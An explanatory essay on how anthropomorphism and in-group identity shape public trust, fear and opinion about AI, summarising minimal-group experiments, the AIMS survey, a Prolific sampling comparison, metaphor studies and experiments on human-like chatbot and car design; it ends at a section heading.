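# Anthropomorphism, group identity and the public response to AI risk

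## The two tendencies and the responses they may shape

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions, feelings or a personality, to something that is not human. Group identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, and it goes with a habit of sorting others into "us" and "them". Psychologists studied both tendencies for decades before chatbots became common. Both now appear in explanations of why people trust AI systems, fear them, organise against them or give them little thought.

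Two hypothetical translators, Ines and Karl, work for an agency that has bought access to an AI chatbot. Ines tells it about her day in the evenings and calls it a friend. The agency now gives it the contracts that used to go to Karl, and he calls it a rival. "Friend" and "rival" are both words for people, so each of them may be anthropomorphising. "Rival" also implies sides, but it doesn't specify who is on Karl's. His side might include Ines and every other human, or only the translators of his own country, whom he would like to protect from cheaper ones abroad.

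### What counts as anthropomorphism

*On seeing human* (2007) introduced a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise, covering the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, give wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes as examples. They explain that anthropomorphism matters because seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether it can influence people socially, whether they hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral concern.

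Some researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" more loosely. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, describe a tendency to see human-like shapes in the environment. A face-like pattern on a robot's casing may well start someone thinking of the robot as a person, but trust and fear are affected by attributing feelings or intentions to the robot, which takes more than seeing a face.

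Mind perception is a broader term for judging how much mind another being has. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers often divide it into two dimensions. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and act, and experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, pleasure or fear. A person can perceive much of one and little of the other. Karl might think the chatbot has a lot of agency but no experience, while Ines might think it plans poorly but is fond of her. Both terms describe the observer's judgement, whereas autonomy and sentience describe the system itself. Autonomy is a system's capacity to govern its own actions, and sentience is the capacity to have positive and negative experiences.

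Anthropomorphism is different from automatic social behaviour towards computers, though people often confuse the two. Suppose Ines types "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot, and laughs when a colleague asks whether it would mind if she stopped. She is following a social habit without attributing human qualities to the chatbot. Freire and colleagues discuss a related idea, sociomorphing, which means perceiving real but non-human social capacities. Researchers who use the term argue that people respond socially to entities they do not anthropomorphise. Conversely, someone who knows that the other party is a computer may still respond as though it had a human-like mind. Counting polite messages is therefore a poor way to measure anthropomorphism, and a questionnaire may miss some of it even if everyone denies that software has feelings.

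A reasoned belief that a system has a mind is different again. A philosopher might study how a model works, weigh the arguments and conclude that it understands language or is sentient. She could be wrong, but her conclusion rests on evidence about the system and she can revise it. Freire and colleagues recommend distinguishing observed performance from claims about underlying capacities, and assessing each capacity separately, because an argument that a system reasons doesn't show that it suffers. They don't claim that attributing psychological properties to a machine is always a mistake, and the definition of anthropomorphism doesn't imply this either.

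People can also take a halfway position, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. When Karl says the chatbot "thinks this clause is about tax", he may mean only that he knows which error it will make.

### In-groups, out-groups and the minimal group experiments

An in-group is the group a person counts as "us", and an out-group is any group they count as "them". Members don't have to know each other. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) defines a group as a collection of people who see themselves as members of the same category, have some emotional stake in it and roughly agree on how to value it. A nation fits that definition, and humanity might. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray,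 2020) uses the word panhumanism for identification with all human beings as one in-group.

Before the 1970s, the leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they wanted the same scarce things. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had shown this at boys' holiday camps, where he set groups against each other in contests that only one side could win, and friendships broke up once the friends were on opposing sides. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether the contest was necessary. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, his 1970 article for Scientific American, reported that it apparently was not, since dividing people into groups was enough.

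The experiments removed everything that normally makes a group matter. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the first participants were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a single school. They estimated the number of dots on a screen or, in another version, said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, supposedly based on his answers. They had actually assigned the boys at random, and no boy knew who else was in his group, according to *Minimal Group Effect* by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas.

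Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group label, and never gave any to himself. A psychology course from Lumen Learning explains that some pairs came from his own group, some from the other group and some from both, so that Tajfel could work out which goal a boy was pursuing. In an invented example, a boy can give 12 points to a member of his own group and 11 to a member of the other, or he can give 9 and 3. The 12–11 split gives more to his own group and more to the pair as a whole. The 9–3 split is better only in that it puts his group further ahead of the other.

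The boys favoured their own group but also cared about fairness, which popular retellings tend to leave out. Tajfel and Turner report that when participants favoured their group, they cared more about its lead over the other group than about the amount it received, and gave up absolute gains to widen that lead. Participants were less inclined to maximise the total when both recipients came from the out-group, even though generosity would have taken nothing from their own group. Michael Billig and Tajfel got the same results in 1973 after telling participants that the assignment was random. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel's main research report, written with Billig, Bundy and Flament, stresses that neither self-interest nor earlier hostility could have produced the pattern.

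The boys may have been trying to please the experimenters, who had mentioned groups and then asked for allocations. Tajfel and Turner answer that participants' reports afterwards showed no shared idea of the "right" way to behave, that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis and that this minority did not always conform to it. They add that even if a hint was enough, someone must still explain why it so easily produces competition and not, say, an alliance to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. This is a good reply to the charge of mere obedience, but a weaker one to the charge of artificiality. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises the experiments on that ground. Outside the laboratory people allocate things by merit, need, past favours and acquaintance, and Tajfel's participants could use none of these. The experiments show that a label alone can produce favouritism,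 but not how much a label adds when people know more.

Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey raised a different objection in 2025. In the classic design, two boys who share a group also share something else, such as a similar dot estimate or the same result on a coin toss. Ramsey's *Group bias and discrimination* describes experiments that removed the groups but kept the similarity. Online participants in Britain, 238 per experiment, learned only whether another individual had matched them on an arbitrary choice or coin flip, yet they showed much the same bias when allocating money. In a simpler task, with 75 people per experiment, participants gave matching individuals 43.1 per cent more than non-matching ones. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) presents the work as running counter to traditional theories, but Ramsey is more careful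 and says that group division and social identity still matter. The dispute may make little practical difference for AI, because other humans share both a label and an obvious likeness with us, while a chatbot lacks the label and perhaps the likeness too.

Favouritism of this kind also appears outside Britain. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, had 1,850 people choose between a selfish option and one that gave up a little of their own money to benefit someone else. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the recipient was in the participant's own group. Favouritism appeared in every country, but its size varied a lot. After sorting people into groups with a colour task, the experimenters had them compete against an out-group member for a bonus, so the 4.57 figure reflects rivalry as well as the group label.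 Reviewing the wider literature, Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that favouritism grows when members feel they share a common fate and shrinks when experimenters emphasise equality.

People can favour their own group without wanting to hurt another, so someone who prefers humans to machines isn't necessarily hostile to machines. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* describes an experiment by Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein in which group members could either help their own side or harm the other. They mostly helped their own side, even after repeated conflict. The boys in Tajfel's study preferred a wide lead over the other group, but the results probably differ because his matrices often allowed a bigger lead only at the other group's expense.

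Not every out-group provokes competition. Tajfel and Turner name three conditions for it. People must have made the group membership part of how they see themselves, the situation must allow comparison on some valued dimension, and the out-group must seem worth comparing themselves with. Few people ordinarily think of themselves as human as opposed to something else, and whether AI gives them a reason to is an empirical question.

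### Realistic threat and identity threat

Karl could feel two kinds of threat. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's safety, jobs or resources, and he would feel it if he expected to lose his income. An identity threat is a perceived danger to what makes a group distinct or valued. He could feel this while still earning his full salary, if he had always believed that only a human could translate a joke and then saw software do it.

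The distinction resembles one that John Turner drew between realistic competition, which requires incompatible goals, and social competition, for which comparison is often enough. Tajfel and Turner expected the losers of a realistic contest to resent the winners, who have taken something from them, but thought the losers of a social contest might accept the winners' superiority if they regarded the contest as fair. If the same pattern applies to AI, which is a guess that Tajfel and Turner did not test, people might concede that a machine translates better than they do and still oppose it over wages.

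### Opinion, complacency and coordination

Opinion is the easiest public response to measure, because researchers can ask people what they think. Surveys cover general attitudes, support for policies and risk perception, which is a person's own estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is. Wording matters a good deal, because a question about "AI" will not measure the same worry as a question about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks.

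Complacency means checking less or taking fewer precautions than the known risk warrants, so measuring it requires observing behaviour and comparing it with a benchmark. An experimenter can plant errors in a known share of a chatbot's answers, then count how many of the errors participants accept and how often they check the source. Trust questionnaires, which may separate cognitive trust (based on judged competence) from affective trust (based on felt warmth or closeness), help explain the results but can't replace them. If the agency's chatbot almost never makes a mistake, Ines can trust it highly and check it rarely without being complacent. People disagree about how much precaution future dangers warrant, so any charge of complacency about those dangers is also disputed.

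Coordination is people acting together towards a shared aim. Outside the laboratory, it can be seen in votes, donations, signatures, strikes and attendance at meetings. In the laboratory, researchers study it with games such as the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Both do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, while the hare is a small, safe catch. A player who wants the stag therefore has to expect the other to hunt it too. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, by Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, combines this game with minimal groups to study how expected cooperation contributes to favouritism. Worried people likewise need to expect others to join them before they form a protest movement. Everybody in Karl's agency might oppose the chatbot and still do nothing because each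 expects the others to stay quiet.

### Four rival predictions

One prediction is that people find human-like systems reassuring. A system with a name, a voice and a friendly manner would feel familiar, so people would trust it as they would a pleasant colleague and check its work less. If so, an experimenter who makes a system's manner friendlier without changing its accuracy should find that people trust it more and check its work less.

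The opposite prediction is that people will fear AI more if it seems human. A machine that seems to have intentions might have bad ones. Tajfel and Turner also argue that a group feels more pressure to be distinct from an out-group as the out-group becomes more comparable. Few people mind that a calculator is better at sums, but a system that chats and jokes competes with people at things they think of as human. Turner's own test of the argument about out-groups, with 144 male undergraduates in discussion groups, only partly supported it. On some measures the students were more biased against a similar group than a dissimilar one, but the pattern depended on whether they had heard that one group was definitely superior.

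The other pair of predictions concerns relations among human beings. Jackson and colleagues propose that an AI out-group unites people. A Christian and a Muslim have a lot in common when compared with a robot, including being flesh and blood, and this contrast may strengthen panhumanism and weaken prejudice. The proposal builds on the common in-group identity model, according to which people treat former outsiders better once a larger "we" includes them.

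Jackson and colleagues derive the opposite forecast from the older theory of realistic group conflict. If machines take jobs, human groups will have to compete harder for those that remain, and people will turn on immigrants and foreign workers. The Industrial Revolution similarly worsened ethnic and class hostility in Europe and the United States, and the outsourcing of American jobs to India and China led to anti-Asian prejudice. AI could also divide people more directly by giving them something new to disagree about.

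None of these predictions has to hold for everyone. The same voice might calm Ines and unsettle Karl, and Karl might feel closer to humanity in general while voting to keep foreign translators out. The two pairs of predictions also interact. If Ines counts the chatbot among her friends, it is hardly an out-group for her, so she and Karl can't unite against it.

### How to read d and a Bayes factor

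An effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. At d = 0.2, the averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If scores in both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, a random member of the higher-scoring group then scores higher than a random member of the other about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for no effect and about 71 per cent for d = 0.8.

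A Bayes factor is the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. A factor of 10 for an effect over no effect means that the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists, and a factor of one tenth means that they are ten times as probable if it does not. A factor near 1 means that the data hardly favour either hypothesis, so it is not evidence of no effect. Even a very large factor can accompany a very small effect.

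## Why people see a mind in AI, and how many do

Ines calls the chatbot a friend and Karl calls it a rival, and one psychological theory can explain both. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set it out in *On seeing human* to explain why anthropomorphism comes and goes, since the same person may plead with a car one day and treat it as an object the next. They proposed three causes: knowledge of humans that comes to mind very easily, the wish to understand and predict things, and the need for company.

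### Knowledge of people comes to mind first

People know a lot about themselves and other humans, and start learning it early in life. When they meet something unfamiliar, they use this knowledge to make sense of it, then correct their understanding if they learn more about the thing itself. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) give the example of young children, who anthropomorphise animals freely but do so less as experience and culture teach them what animals are like. Adults anthropomorphise a thing more when it looks or moves like a human.

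A chatbot has no face, but its use of language can give the impression of a mind. Until recently only people could keep up a long and varied conversation, and Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes treated the apt use of words as the only reliable outward sign of thought. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can now hold such conversations, but that does not settle whether they think. Freire and colleagues compare the impression of a mind to seeing faces in clouds. Grammar may strengthen the impression, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes the program the speaker.

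Chatbots also use phrases that people normally use about themselves. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 logged ChatGPT replies and several OpenAI models' replies to 100 of their own prompts, and sorted the human-like phrasing into 17 kinds. Their examples include "I think", "I apologize for the confusion" and "Glad you enjoyed it!" Another is "I don't have a personal name like a human, but", in which the chatbot uses the first person while saying it isn't human. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, and the researchers chose half of the logged replies because they contained words like "I" and "you". The study therefore shows how varied these phrases are, but not how common.

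*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists perceived membership of the in-group, along with voice and gestures, among the things that lead people to anthropomorphise robots. If the same is true of chatbots, Ines may see hers as more like a person because she already counts it as one of "us".

### The wish to predict

The second cause is effectance motivation, the wish to deal competently with one's surroundings. Treating a thing as a person gives people a ready-made way to explain it. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and Heider later wrote that the film was chaotic when seen as mere movement but became orderly once viewers attributed motives to the shapes.

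Early evidence for this cause was weak. In one study, people rated the less predictable of two dogs as more human-like, but the dogs might have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. Waytz and colleagues therefore varied how unpredictable a thing seemed in four studies, and found that people anthropomorphised it more when it seemed less predictable. In a fifth study, giving participants an incentive to predict a thing's behaviour accurately also increased anthropomorphism. In a sixth, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and easier to understand, though this doesn't show that participants could predict it any better.

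A chatbot can easily trigger this motive. It may answer the same question differently on two days, or fail at something easy after succeeding at something hard. Karl's income depends on knowing which contracts it will get wrong, so he has more reason than most to wonder what it is "trying" to do. He doesn't have to like the chatbot to wonder about this. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) points out that people seek affiliation with friends but monitor and anticipate their enemies, and that both involve thinking about another's mind.

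Waytz and colleagues note that the motive doesn't lead to anthropomorphism when a thing brings to mind a more suitable concept than a human one, because people use that concept instead. A programmer who wants to know why a chatbot failed may look at its logs, while Karl can draw only on what he knows about other translators.

### The need for company

The third cause, sociality motivation, is the need to feel connected to others, which people who lack human company can meet by finding a companion elsewhere. Waytz and colleagues review studies in which chronically lonely people were more inclined to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets. These comparisons can't show that loneliness is the cause, because lonely people may differ from others in many ways. Experiments provide better evidence. Making participants feel lonely increased their belief in supernatural agents such as God and led them to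 describe their pets as more human-like.

The gadgets in that research could not hold a conversation. If the theory applies to chatbots, people with less company should see more of a mind in the same chatbot, and Ines should see more of one on an evening alone than after dinner with friends. A chatbot may also combine all three causes, because it talks like a person, is hard to predict and can provide company at any hour. In *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), Waytz and colleagues wrote that the three factors appear to account for a significant amount of the variation in anthropomorphism. They were judging their own theory, and their conclusion doesn't show how many people now see a mind in AI.

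### Two scores for one mind

To measure mind perception, researchers usually ask people to rate how much something has each of several capacities, often on a slider from 0 to 100. Gray and colleagues arrived at the division into agency and experience by looking at which ratings rise and fall together. They used principal component analysis, which reduces many ratings to a few underlying dimensions, as Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Agency included recognising emotion, along with self-control, morality and memory. A chatbot that correctly detects that a user is upset therefore shows agency, and it would show experience only if it were upset itself. Other researchers have since argued for one, three or five dimensions, so the number isn't settled.

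People rate AI's ability to think far above its ability to feel, a gap that a single average would hide. The difference matters morally because people who think a system can suffer may worry about mistreating it, while people who think it can plan may blame it for harm or fear what it will do. Some researchers vary a system's autonomy and sentience separately in experiments for a similar reason. Culture may also affect the two ratings differently. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Spatola and colleagues asked people about scenes of humans interacting with robots. Animistic beliefs (that objects can have a soul or spirit) increased the attribution of thought but not emotion among East Asian participants, and of emotion but not thought among Western participants.

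"AI" is also too broad a category to have just one score for agency and one for experience. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, explains that most social-science models treat AI as a single thing even though AI systems have rapidly become more diverse. Ali Ladak and colleagues mapped perceptions of mind and morality across 14 AI entities and 12 others. Each entity's two scores give it a position on a map, and the non-AI entities make the positions easier to interpret. For example, a hypothetical chatbot's score of 30 for experience means little until we know whether people give a mouse 10 or 80.

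How much moral concern people think they should show for an AI can depend on its type. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked Americans how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest at 3.43, just ahead of human-like companion robots at 3.34. Complex language algorithms, the item closest to a chatbot's inner workings, scored 2.90, and video-game characters scored lowest at 2.46.

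### The AIMS survey

Those answers come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run since 2021. In the first wave, researchers surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the second, they put the same questions to 1,169 people in April and May 2023. They then ran a supplement with different questions from May to July, with 1,099 people, and another wave in late 2024. They recruited new people each time and matched them to census figures for traits such as age, income and education.

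Participants saw a definition of sentience wherever the word appeared. The survey defined "robots/AIs" broadly, as "intelligent entities built by humans" that may exist now or in the future, including virtual copies of human brains, so some participants may have had an android from a film in mind when they answered.

Participants rated four capacities of current AIs from 0 to 100. Between 2021 and 2023, ratings rose from 62.7 to 67.1 for thinking analytically, from 51.4 to 53.8 for being rational, from 34.3 to 36.8 for experiencing emotions, and from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings. All four increases were statistically significant but small. Answers to another set of questions, scored from 0 to 10, did not change significantly. In 2023, participants gave 4.04 to the idea that the average AI has intentions and 3.23 to the idea that the average robot has consciousness.

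The supplement asked about large language models in particular, and their scores were lower, at 57.7 for thinking analytically and 31.9 for having feelings. This is odd if fluent language makes people see a mind, because these are the systems that produce it. The definitions may explain the lower scores, since participants read that language models were "algorithms" trained on massive datasets, a much less human description than "intelligent entities".

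In late 2024, 17 per cent of a representative sample of Americans said that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent said it did not and 38 per cent were unsure, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). In the spring of 2023 the shares were 18.8, 42.2 and 39.0 per cent, which was not a significant change from 2021 either. The share who believed that sentient AI existed hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, although chatbots became commonplace in that time.

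Pauketat and colleagues also combine the ratings into a mind perception index, which was 45.6 in late 2024. A simple average of the four capacity scores is 45.5 for 2021 and 48.6 for 2023. If the index is calculated the same way, the increase between 2021 and 2023 had disappeared by late 2024. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is unweighted and the researchers advise caution about trends. The institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but neither Pauketat's summary of that year nor the institute's February 2026 report includes results from them.

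Respondents to the same survey expressed both concern for AI and fear of it. In 2023, 71.1 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 37.7 per cent supported giving them legal rights. Over the two years in which the capacity scores rose, the share who thought AI might harm future generations rose from 69.2 to 74.7 per cent, and the share who thought it might harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent. These figures can't show whether the people who saw more of a mind in AI felt more threatened by it.

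### Support for banning sentient AI

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 57.7 per cent in 2021 and 66 per cent in late 2024, but the 2023 results make the apparent rise hard to trust. In the main survey that year, 61.5 per cent supported the ban, while in the supplement, finished two months later, 69.5 per cent supported the same proposal. That eight-point gap is about as large as the apparent rise over three years. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the later date, the surrounding questions (which focused more on risks to humans) or chance could explain the gap. The increase from 2021 to 2023 also just missed statistical significance after they corrected for testing many questions at once.

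A reader who sees only the headline could easily confuse this ban with others in the survey. In the supplement, 62.9 per cent wanted to ban AI that is smarter than humans, 64.4 per cent data centres large enough to train it, and 72.3 per cent robot-human hybrids. Smarter-than-human AI need not be sentient, and robot-human hybrids raise different worries from both. Support was similar for all of these bans, so much of it probably reflects a general wariness of radical technology, or a willingness to agree with whatever ban a survey proposes, rather than a considered view about sentience. The percentages in the 2024 comparison exclude everyone who chose "no opinion", so the 66 per cent is a share of those who gave an opinion.

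Still, support was far higher than the 24.4 per cent that the median forecaster on an online forecasting platform had predicted before the 2021 survey. Loaded wording may not explain much of the difference, judging by a related question in the supplement about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was 69.1 per cent when the question presented the arguments for it and 65.9 per cent when it presented the critics' view.

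### The same questions on Prolific

Many studies of how people perceive AI recruit participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and to the 1,099 in their usual sample. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age, sex and ethnicity.

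| Late 2024, figures from Pauketat and colleagues | Representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI does not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Mind perception index | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Perceived threat index | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Support for banning sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

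The samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions, but with more than a thousand people in each, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The gap in perceived threat, for example, is only a quarter of a scale point. The differences in beliefs about sentience and in support for a ban are large enough to matter. A politician who saw only the Prolific figure would think a modest majority wanted the ban, but in the other sample the majority was two to one.

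One explanation is that Prolific users know AI better and so find it less mysterious and less frightening. The researchers tested explanations of this kind with a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part predicted by measured differences between the groups and a part left over. Prolific users scored 5.0 points lower on mind perception than the other sample, but the measured differences, including age, income, politics and experience with AI, predicted that they would score about 2.2 points higher. That leaves about 7.2 points unexplained by anything the researchers measured. Exposure to stories and news about AI raised the predicted score for Prolific users, so that kind of familiarity can't be why they scored lower.

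Reweighting a Prolific sample for age or education therefore can't make it representative. The other sample's members came from commercial survey panels, so they might also differ from the public in ways a census doesn't record. This problem affects experiments less than opinion polls, because experiments compare people from the same pool under different conditions. But Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message may persuade the wider public less than it persuades Prolific users.

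### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people describe AI in their own words, whereas surveys with fixed questions show how people react to a researcher's words. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, asking, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", and 11,790 of the answers were usable. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

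The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, a search engine, at 9 per cent, and an assistant, at 8 per cent. Only 2 per cent compared AI to a friend, as Ines does. The closest comparison to Karl's "rival" was a thief, meaning a threat to other people's work and livelihoods. It accounted for 57 answers, or 0.5 per cent.

To measure anthropomorphism, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in each answer. The score is

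log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)],

where P is the probability the model gives to each word. Suppose that in "AI is a teacher" the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" a probability of 0.2. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is above zero, so the answer counts as anthropomorphic. The researchers scored warmth and competence separately, by comparing each answer with lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

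Over the period, anthropomorphism rose by 34 per cent and warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. They may have begun to see AI as more like a person. But the products also changed, and someone who starts using AI to draft her letters may call it an assistant only because it does an assistant's work.

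Metaphors partly predicted trust in AI. Demographic traits and frequency of AI use explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and anthropomorphism another 6. Warmth and competence predicted trust much better than anthropomorphism did, and women used more anthropomorphic metaphors than men but trusted AI less. A human-like image of AI evidently doesn't guarantee trust. Because each person took part only once, the study can't show whether the image affected trust, trust affected the image, or something else affected both.

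Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, and it closely matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. But they recruited it on Prolific, and in the AIMS comparison, Prolific users differed from the general public even after adjustment for such traits. The change over time is more believable than the exact percentages, provided Prolific's users stayed much the same from month to month.

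### Whether "it thinks" is a literal belief

Participants who used human-like metaphors often denied that AI has feelings. One compared AI to a robot that tries to think but "has no feelings", and another to a human brain that "operates without emotions". The scoring method can't reliably detect such qualifications. It would probably score "AI is like a librarian" as more anthropomorphic than "AI is like a library", although both may mean only that AI is a good place to look things up. The researchers had also told participants that accuracy was not the point.

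The AIMS results suggest that people can mean "it thinks" literally without implying that AI has an inner life. People rated AI at 67.1 for thinking analytically in 2023 but at 36.5 for having feelings, and fewer than one in five said that any existing AI was sentient. In the other survey, metaphors for AI became markedly more human-like between May 2023 and August 2024, but in AIMS the share of Americans who believed in sentient AI was no higher in late 2024 than in spring 2023.

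People can also anthropomorphise more than their answers reveal. When participants in the study by Waytz and colleagues considered unpredictable objects, brain scans showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds. Epley says in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that perceiving a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". The scans are evidence that describing things as having minds is more than a habit of speech. But the activity could accompany imagining a mind as well as believing in one, since novel readers also think about the minds of characters they know are invented.

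Asking the question in more than one way helps to separate firm beliefs from passing answers. In 2023, 18.8 per cent of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, and 20.0 per cent chose the option that it already was when asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient. The share of believers is therefore fairly stable, even if some of them answered carelessly. The share of firm sceptics depended more on how the question was put. When people could say they were unsure, 23.8 per cent said that AI could never be sentient, but only 10.0 per cent chose "never" when they were asked to guess a number of years and had no "not sure" option.

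## How human-like design raises trust and lowers caution

Suppose the translation agency renames its chatbot Alex, adds a photo of a smiling man and has it ask Ines about her weekend, but doesn't improve its translations. Critics of such designs expect the human touches to lead Ines to attribute a mind or warmth to the chatbot. They expect her then to trust it more, think mistakes are less likely, and so check less of its work. Any of these steps could happen without the next.

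Freire and colleagues call it anthropomimesis when designers add human-like cues, and keep anthropomorphism for the user's response. The distinction matters for experiments because researchers can randomly assign people to see a name and a photo, but not to believe there is a mind behind them.

### A self-driving car called Iris

In an early test of the chain, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator (*The Mind in the Machine*, 2014). One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that controlled its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. The average was 2.6 for the ordinary car, 5.9 for the nameless self-driving car and 7.3 for Iris.

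Later in the simulation, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers measured heart rate and asked 42 students to judge from videos how startled each participant looked, reasoning that people who trusted the car would stay calmer. People in the Iris group were calmer than those whose self-driving car had no name (d = 0.68). They also blamed the car less for the crash, which was clearly the other driver's fault.

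However, participants' answers to questions about trust did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars. The evidence that people trusted Iris more therefore comes mostly from how calm they were, and a pleasant voice might calm someone who has no opinion of the car's driving. An experimenter also read out the instructions for the nameless car, while Iris used recordings, so the voice giving instructions differed between the groups.

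Waytz and colleagues also filmed how much time people spent looking away from the road, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring caution. People looked away 2.8 per cent of the time with the nameless car and 2.7 per cent with Iris. People in both groups rarely looked away, so a voice might still make them less attentive on a long, boring drive. General Motors paid for part of the research.

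### Eight versions of a financial adviser

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied how a chatbot's human-like design affects perceived risk. They recruited 1,256 people through Prolific, most of them American, and had them ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot, which then recommended an investment, had either a computer image or a photo of a person, was called either "bot#156" or "David", and wrote in either a distant, procedural style or a friendly, conversational one. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the eight possible combinations.

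Participants used seven-point scales to rate how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. "Risk" here meant the risk of one investment, not the dangers of AI. The researchers measured cognitive trust (in the adviser's competence) separately from affective trust (in its warmth).

The most human-like design scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like one (d = 0.35). Conversational language added 0.29 points on average and the photo 0.20, but the name made almost no difference. None of the designs led to significantly more trust of either kind. But people who *perceived* the adviser as more human-like trusted it more, whichever design they saw. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how much each rating changed for every extra point on another.

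| Association, from Reani and colleagues | Change per extra point |
|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness and cognitive trust | +0.218 |
| Perceived human-likeness and affective trust | +0.401 |
| Cognitive trust and perceived risk | −0.359 |
| Affective trust and perceived risk | +0.105 |
| Perceived human-likeness and perceived risk, with both kinds of trust held constant | +0.120 |

An indirect effect is the part of an effect that passes through something in between. To calculate it, researchers multiply the first path by the second. An extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 more points of cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.359 fewer points of perceived risk, so the indirect effect through cognitive trust is

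0.218 × (−0.359) = −0.078.

The same calculation for affective trust gives 0.401 × 0.105 = +0.042. Adding the direct association gives the total:

0.120 − 0.078 + 0.042 = +0.084.

The total is positive, so people who found the adviser more human-like thought the investment slightly *riskier*. Cognitive trust lowered perceived risk, as the chain predicts, but the other two paths together raised it by more. Affective trust slightly raised perceived risk in the regressions and had no significant effect in a second analysis that estimated all the paths together. Yet Reani and colleagues write in their abstract that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. Age, gender, education, income, human-likeness and both kinds of trust together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

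The pattern varied with how much people thought they knew about finance. The indirect effect of human-likeness on perceived risk through cognitive trust was −0.093 among people who rated their knowledge as low and −0.060 among those who rated it as high. The direct association was close to zero for the first group and 0.161 for the second. When all the paths are added up, human-likeness made almost no difference to how risky the investment seemed to self-rated novices, while people who considered themselves knowledgeable found it riskier when the adviser seemed more human. The evidence for the second difference is borderline, and people who rate their knowledge highly may just be confident.

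### Why the paths don't prove a cause

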